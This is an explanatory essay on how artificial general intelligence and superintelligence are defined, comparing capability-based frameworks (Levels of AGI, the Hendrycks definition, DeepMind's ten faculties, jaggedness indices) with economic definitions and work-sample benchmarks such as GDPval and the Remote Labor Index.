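# Defining artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: criteria, analogies and objections

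## Where the terms come from and what a definition must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is broadly as capable as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people across nearly all mental tasks. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms but disagree on what would count as either. Some define AGI as matching an ordinary adult on mental tasks, while others define it as doing most paid work or learning new skills as quickly as a person does. Definitions of superintelligence compare it with anything from the cleverest single human to the whole of humanity. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reviews the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades and concludes that none is generally accepted.

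### Narrow AI and the word "general"

The founders of AI in the 1950s hoped for machines with broad, humanlike abilities. Their successors mostly built narrow AI, systems that perform well at one kind of task and cannot carry that ability to others. IEEE's reference entry *Artificial general intelligence* lists translation, protein structure prediction and game play as typical cases. The best-known example is probably Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

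Some researchers thought the field had lost its way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "AGI" became popular around the turn of the century as a way of getting back to the original goal. Not everyone took it kindly. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, describes the term in the same article as "a pejorative", because it sorted colleagues into those doing the meaningful work and those wasting their time. (Bryson also points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work, game-playing included, later helped machine intelligence along.)

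The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. The paper defines the relevant AI as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any part of industrial or military work "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They need not be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they can replace people in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle.

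The phrase spread from a book title; hardly anyone picked it up from Gubrud. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking this title too controversial and emailing friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, seemed insulting because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them.

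A workshop followed in 2006 and a full conference in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser 2013), Goertzel said the workshop showed that many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

Goertzel saw early that the term "artificial general intelligence" had weak points. No real system is totally general, since each will be better at some problems than others. And outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a very clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a colleague, Marcus Hutter, had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

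The idea of a machine cleverer than any person is older than the phrase. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s (Tewari, 2026, *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*). The philosopher Bostrom (1997) defined "superintelligence" in the same year as Gubrud's paper.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new phrase the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including a program that recommends films. In federal documents from late 2026, the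 phrase therefore does not indicate how capable a system is. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies", according to Tewari.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 and has updated since, is a reasonable specimen to try definitions on. OpenAI built it to use software much as an office worker does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs and producing finished documents, as Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported at the launch. The AGI Society collected its scores a week later:

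| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a desktop computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Explore unfamiliar game-like worlds and work out the goal without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

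Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. The AGI Society points out that a company's models may be able to do things together that no single one of them can do.

The percentages are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank Astra's abilities. But these systems are known to have what people in the field call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In early 2025, models that could answer doctoral-level science questions were still miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Critics now name other gaps. IEEE mentions persistent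 memory, causal reasoning and the ability to keep learning without overwriting earlier knowledge. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to count against that judgement, although a different model found the proof.

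### Five blanks

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence nearly always compare a machine with people. Such a comparison must specify five things, but authors often state only two or three and leave the reader to guess the rest.

- The comparison group: the people one measures the system against. The median adult, the top expert in each field and a large organisation are all "humans" in some sense, and a system could easily beat the first while losing badly to the last.
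- The range of tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Robots proved so clumsy that common definitions of AGI lost their physical half, as Mitchell told Scientific American. Science News describes the later narrowing, first to whatever a person could do at a computer and then to the economically valuable part of that.
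- The level required. This is independent of range. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate, to borrow two examples from Musser. Level also includes reliability: being right on average is a weaker demand than being right often enough that nobody has to check.
- The resources allowed, meaning time, money and tools. In early 2025 a single puzzle from ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of the test in the table, cost OpenAI's o3 model about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, Science News reported. Those prices are long out of date. The question of whether a $3,000 answer counts is not.
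- Whether the system must act without help. Someone usually chooses the problem, supplies the files and decides when the result is good enough. A definition can allow all that or forbid it.

Astra easily meets the definition "as good as humans at most tasks" under one reading of its terms. In this reading, "humans" means the median adult, the tasks are mathematics problems and screen-based puzzles, and "as good as" means a higher average score. Astra may use any amount of computing and any software set-up, and a person hands it each problem. Few adults could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, and on ARC-AGI-3 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels.

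Changing one filling at a time changes what the scores show. If the tasks include everything on Minsky's list, a model without hands cannot grease a car, and whether it still manages "most" tasks depends on how much of human activity is physical. If "as good as" means reliable enough to use a desktop computer unsupervised, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 looks well short. If everyone has to use the same test software, the ARC-AGI-3 score is 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a set-up that preserves OpenAI's own record of the model's reasoning from one step to the next. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is an unfair aid or more like letting a person keep their memory between moves, and nothing in the sentence settles it. If the comparison group is the best specialist in every field, the mathematics score is still impressive but is not evidence of skill in law or surgery. If the system must find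 its own problems to work on, none of these scores is relevant, because somebody else wrote the tests.

A definition that uses the word "most" must also specify whether it counts kinds of task, the hours people spend on them, or the wages employers pay for them. A system that covers half of one total may cover a tenth of another.

Gubrud's definition is more specific than the sample sentence on some points. It states the range of tasks (industrial and military operations), and its reference to replacing human brains suggests a system that works largely unaided. But Gubrud set no limit on cost. A machine that ran a mine at a hundred times the cost of the people it replaced would fit the definition but contribute little to the runaway arms production that Gubrud worried about.

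### Operational definitions and the uses of a definition

An operational definition specifies the test or measurement used to decide whether a system qualifies. Under the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has AGI if it can enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. According to the AGI Society, the AI writers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

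Many definitions that sound operational are not fully operational. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman", which their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called "a very practical, empirical definition". But as Scientific American observed, the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to set the human benchmark. Morris said that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research.

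The drawback of a fully operational definition is that a system may pass the test without having what the test was meant to measure. Mitchell's example is the bar exam. A person who passes it can probably do much else that lawyers do, because those abilities tend to occur together in people, but nothing guarantees that they do in a machine. The ARC-AGI puzzles were an attempt to avoid this problem by testing how well a system handles patterns it has not seen before. The computer scientist Ben Recht, speaking to Science News, criticised the test as "so specific and weird". ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, warns that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

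How precise a definition must be depends on its use. A research community can work with a loose one. Goertzel wanted the AGI conferences open to every approach, and a vague name probably helped. Forecasts need more precision. In 1997 Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. Two people observing the same machines that year could disagree about whether he was right if they defined superhuman AI differently.

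In contracts and laws, money and legal duties depend on how terms are defined. OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a trigger in their agreement. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked at Astra's launch whether the company was formally declaring AGI and replied that the term no longer had that role; he had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Legislators have a harder task because their definitions must apply to everyone. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". The US order renaming AI "super intelligence" adopted the name before defining it and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc,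 2026).

Arguments about risk place different demands on a definition. They depend mainly on what a system could bring about once people use it, and much less on what goes on inside it, which is why Gubrud could set consciousness aside in half a sentence.

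## AGI as matching human mental abilities

The most direct way to fill in these blanks is to compare machines with the human mind. When Legg and Goertzel popularised the term AGI, they used it to mean a machine that could do the mental tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position: Levels of AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, is one of three detailed attempts to do so. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published another in October 2025, and DeepMind published the third in March 2026. All three assume that human intelligence is general, which some researchers deny.

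### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues place systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and is classed as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
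| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple language program from 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
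| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this cell is superintelligence) |

A September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and still listed no general system above Level 1. The paper describes "Competent AGI" as closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, which for writing in English means people who are literate and fluent in it. The comparison group therefore changes from task to task, and Level 2 is a good deal harder than "as good as an average person". Somebody who matched the median Portuguese translator, the median tax accountant and the median bridge player would be unusual, and a Competent AGI has to do this for most mental tasks. The difference is much smaller if most tasks on the list are things nearly every adult does, like reading a timetable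 or summarising a phone call, because almost all adults then belong to the comparison group.

Morris and colleagues describe what a good benchmark would contain but supply no such list. It would include tasks that people value, some of them open-ended, and tests of metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking), such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks would make a system more general but isn't required. They set no figure for "most" but expect it to be very high and still below 100%, since people also fail at odd things and count as generally intelligent. Showing that a system is not an AGI is easier, because it only requires finding tasks that people typically manage and the system doesn't. Without a list of tasks, it is hard to say where GPT-6 Astra belongs. It would beat nearly all skilled adults at mathematics, but nobody can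 check whether it meets the standard on most tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. The objection seems right, because a program that plays three board games and a system that handles a third of all office work must each go in one of only two columns. But grading breadth also requires a list of tasks, as the grid does.

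Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from the grid, on a scale of six steps: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but people choose which step to use, and they might sensibly keep an AGI as a consultant that acts only when asked. A system can therefore be a Competent AGI while a person picks its tasks and checks its answers. Morris and colleagues also rate a system by what it can demonstrably do, whether or not users get those results in practice. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but noted that most users probably got only Competent results because they found it hard to prompt.

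### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with sixteen broad abilities, dropped six, most of which concern the body and senses such as smell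 and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-authored the definition.

Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities. In general knowledge, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth two points each. In long-term memory retrieval, six points are for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil, and four are for not making things up. One question used to test the latter is what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. To test memory storage, the grader waits a day or a weekend and then asks the system for the name of somebody it met or the plot of a film it watched.

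There is no fixed set of questions. The authors describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They accept that graders will sometimes disagree. These are their own grades:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
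| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only these two models, so the total for a current system can only be guessed, though it has presumably risen. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scored GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 162.5 the following June. But the most striking advances since GPT-5 would add nothing to the total, because the scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that wrote hundreds of mathematical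 manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. GPT-5 lacked 43 points, including ten in memory storage, seven in speed, and six each in working memory, retrieval and vision. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

The authors acknowledge that equal weights are a choice, and so is the division of abilities. The older list of sixteen broad abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If these two domains are merged and the resulting nine are weighted equally, GPT-5 scores 61%. Including physical skills makes a bigger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor skill half the total, so a system with no body and perfect marks for everything else would score 50%.

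It's also doubtful that many well-educated adults would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, which takes more than a degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the comparison group as precisely specified, but observes that the definition leaves open whether an AI must work without help or only perform well when prompted.

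### Ten faculties and a real human sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out DeepMind's newer framework, which draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience and lists a different set of ten abilities. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and suppressing impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

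The lists overlap only partly. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but it is not a faculty here because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. It is meant to be measured separately. Attention, learning and metacognition each have their own heading. Motor control, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude, is included as a form of generation.

Evaluators first test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. Comparing the system with this sample sets a lower bar than comparing it with skilled adults at each task, and probably a lower one than Hendrycks's mastery standard. An advantage is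 that evaluators could actually recruit such a sample.

The result is a profile of scores on ten mental faculties, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before concluding much from that.

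A machine that was above the human median in all ten faculties would meet a standard that few people meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would.

Burnell and colleagues published no scores for real systems because many of the tests they would need do not exist. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Most of the good existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. In its blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google launched a public contest to design evaluations for five of the abilities.

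### Jagged profiles and what an average hides

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, scoring 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories. This unevenness has persisted through several generations of models. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner observes that models keep improving but also keep failing in places that are "kind of confusing".

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) may explain how both can be true. In this economic model, an AI system has the right answer at scattered points on a rough landscape and guesses in between. Better training adds points and shrinks the average gap, but some wide gaps remain because the points fall at random. A user's question is also more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one because a wide gap covers more ground. Users therefore meet worse errors than they would expect from the system's average quality, which is usually the only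 information they have.

Suppose testers score two systems on ten abilities. System X scores 60 on every ability, while System Y scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, but X's minimum score is 60 and Y's is 0. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 60 for X and 0 for Y, because a single zero makes the product zero. If Y's zeros include memory and planning, it can't be trusted with a week's work that X might complete, even if clumsily.

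Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, so X and Y both get 60%. They recognize that an average can hide a serious weakness. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. Averaging also harms their definition less than it first appears to, because they cap each domain at 10 points and require 100% for AGI. A system must get full marks in every domain to qualify, so Y can't make up for its weaknesses with brilliance at mathematics. The average can still make Y look closer to AGI than it is.

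Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, attacks the average on exactly this point, and proposes a family of alternatives. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ and a chosen exponent $p$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls towards 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati prefers the average of $M_p$ over all exponents from −1 to 1, which still gives X 60 and gives Y about 16.

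The combined figure is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, though the original total was 57%. Fourati finds it encouraging that the combined figures are close to the two models' scores on certain hard reasoning tests, but percentages from unrelated tests can agree by accident, especially when only two models are compared.

The zeros cause a more serious problem. Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean is 0. Fourati reports 16 because his formula replaces any zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing zeros with one point out of 100 would give about 39. The geometric mean also rises too much when a zero becomes a modest score. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54. Fourati is right that a total should fall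 when an essential ability is missing, but the size of the fall depends mostly on the replacement for zero, which was chosen for convenience. Reporting all ten scores avoids this problem.

"Levels of AGI" requires a minimum score on *most* tasks, rather than on every task or on average. If the scores of X and Y are percentiles of skilled adults, X is a Competent AGI because it scores 60 on every task, above the required 50. Y is better than everybody at six tasks in ten, which makes it a superintelligence if "most" means more than half, but if "most" means nine in ten, Y does not even reach the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues clearly intend something nearer nine in ten, but they left the percentage open, and Y's classification depends heavily on it. Under the Burnell framework, X is above the median on all ten faculties and Y has four significant weaknesses.

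The later paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of AGI as the floor of a system's abilities, above which spikes may rise, and adds a jaggedness index to measure the spikes. For each task, one subtracts the human average from the model's score, divides by the human standard deviation, and caps the result at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A system that is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount, scores 0, as X would. Y would score about 2.9 out of a possible 3 if we treat its hundreds and zeros as the upper and lower caps.

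They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | AIME, in human standard deviations | ARC-AGI-1, in human standard deviations | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini appears to have become smoother, but some of that is probably an artefact. The AIME has 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25, so its mathematics score had almost no room to pull further ahead. The two columns also use different groups of people, because those who sit the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. The figures are meant only to show how the calculation works, and two tasks are too few to support much more.

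Morris and colleagues argue more broadly that "human-level" need not mean "human-like". People are also uneven, and a model with the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. A machine can match people on average with a different pattern, and Morris and colleagues think a very jagged system could transform some industries long before its weakest abilities meet anyone's threshold for AGI.

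### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

All of this assumes that tests of human memory or reasoning measure the same abilities in a machine. The most familiar reason to doubt this is contamination, which means that the model's training data may have included the questions or close copies of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have documented contamination across widely used sets of tests, and that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years.

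Hendrycks and colleagues answer that graders should reword the questions or use similar new ones, which is easier when the definition does not depend on a fixed set of questions. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and an independent auditor. These measures should stop a model from reciting remembered answers, but they do less to correct for practice. A developer can train a model on thousands of puzzles of the same type as the private ones, whereas the people who supply the human scores usually have little preparation. The model may then get through practice the same score that a person gets by reasoning.

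Models can also use tools to compensate for abilities they lack. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long transcript, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that keeping the whole transcript in view takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. They would accept an added module that kept learning from events.

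Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and users never interact with the model alone. When assessing memory, they care about how well a system keeps track of information over time, not how it does so. They admit that this is a little like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and that a history test taken with a search engine no longer tests memory for history. To partly address this, they would give the human sample the same tools.

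So an assistant that keeps good notes might do well on memory in one framework and badly in the other. The DeepMind approach seems better for predicting what a system can do. Testers can set tasks that last several weeks to check the claim that notes and transcripts fail over that period. Anyone who wants to know what the model itself has learned has more reason to take the tools away.

The deepest doubt is whether mental abilities are related in machines as they are in people. People's scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated, and a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists used these correlations to group narrow abilities, but machines sometimes do well on one ability in a group and badly on another. GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for recognising letters, which includes guessing the missing letter in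 "do_r". GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Either combination would be very strange in an educated adult.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated each language model as a test-taker and looked for the common factor in their scores. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. An earlier study of 591 models had put the factor's share at 66%. Taken at face value, this would make machines more uniform than humans.

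Krakauer lists several more mundane explanations. The models were released over several years, and later ones are better at everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with spelling among children aged five to fifteen, because older children have bigger feet and spell better. The models also share much of their training data, and laboratories tune them for these benchmarks. When Krakauer split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

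None of the five benchmarks tests lasting memory or hearing. A correlation between benchmarks only shows that models which do better on one tend to do better on another, and it would hold even if every model scored close to zero on memory storage. Krakauer's 90% figure is therefore compatible with profiles as jagged as GPT-5's, and it doesn't justify inferring untested abilities from tested ones.

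Hendrycks and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they test the narrow abilities one by one and so rely less on correlations between them. The DeepMind researchers have been more cautious from the start. In 2023 Morris and colleagues warned that human psychological tests might not be valid for computers and said researchers should check this before using them. Burnell and colleagues call their ten faculties a starting point, expect machines to develop abilities that fit none of them, and ask evaluators to report how uncertain each score is. They also concede that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in planning, for example, affects practical work, so for now they advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job as well.

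## AGI as doing most economically valuable work

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the jobs a machine can do and leave open which mental abilities it uses. The best known, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that someone has to steer through every step, though OpenAI's charter doesn't specify how much steering is too much. "Outperform" means doing better than people, presumably those who now do the work for a living, so a system has to beat accountants at accounting and plumbers at plumbing. That is much harder than matching a well-educated adult. The definition doesn't limit the work to what people do at a screen. Because "systems" is plural, a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together satisfy the wording even if none of them could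 do anything else. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, given the word "general".

Sarma and colleagues use a similar but looser definition. They require performance "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough, and they emphasise measurable performance over autonomy. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the company's charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

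### Every task, every job, or a transformed society

Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include physical work but exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Unlike the charter, both require machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

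Katja Grace and colleagues put these definitions to AI researchers in 2023. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. This is strange, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires economic deployment, which would explain a delay. But the survey told people to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anybody had adopted it. Respondents more likely pictured something different when the question mentioned occupations. If so, a change of wording that should have made almost no difference moved the median by 69 years. (The forecasts are also old. They had already moved 13 and 48 years closer since a survey one year earlier.)

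Transformative AI is defined by its effect, a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. It needn't be general, so a narrow system that made energy almost free might qualify. Generality isn't enough either, because a machine that could do any job would not have this effect if it stayed in a laboratory. The definition is hard to apply because one can only confirm such an effect afterwards.

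*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more measurable version suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing it is an AI. AI counts as transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This defines "most", which the charter doesn't. But it uses hiring as a proxy for economic effect, and the narrow energy system would now fail because nobody would hire it as an employee.

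### Making money as a test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test in 2023 in which an AI system would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, write the listings and handle sales, with very little human help. Suleyman meant it to test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI, so even by his account, passing wouldn't show that a system is AGI.

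Most people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so failing the test is no evidence that a system falls below human level. Passing it once is also weak evidence of ability, because if a thousand copies each received $100,000, a few might succeed by luck. A proper version would need a required success rate and a way to account for competition. Once everyone's agents were selling on the same website, profits would shrink, and a system that passed in January could fail in June without getting worse.

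Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, accepted an even looser criterion in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that he thought AGI had already been achieved, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He imagined an agent making a cheap app that briefly became enormously popular. He also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia.

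On that reading, the criterion has little to do with most paid work. A company's value depends on timing and investors' expectations as well as labour. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. A machine that could have done the work of all 13 might still have been useless at nursing or contract law. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on has the same weakness.

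### Two direct tests of paid work

A more direct approach is to give AI systems samples of paid work and see whether experts would accept the results. The two main tests of this kind appeared in October 2025. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses separate office tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects.

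| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories of work |
| Origin | Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work | Freelancers supplied projects they had already completed |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, floor plans, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard for success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The AI's work is at least as good, and a reasonable client would accept it |
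| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a human's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best at launch and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions.

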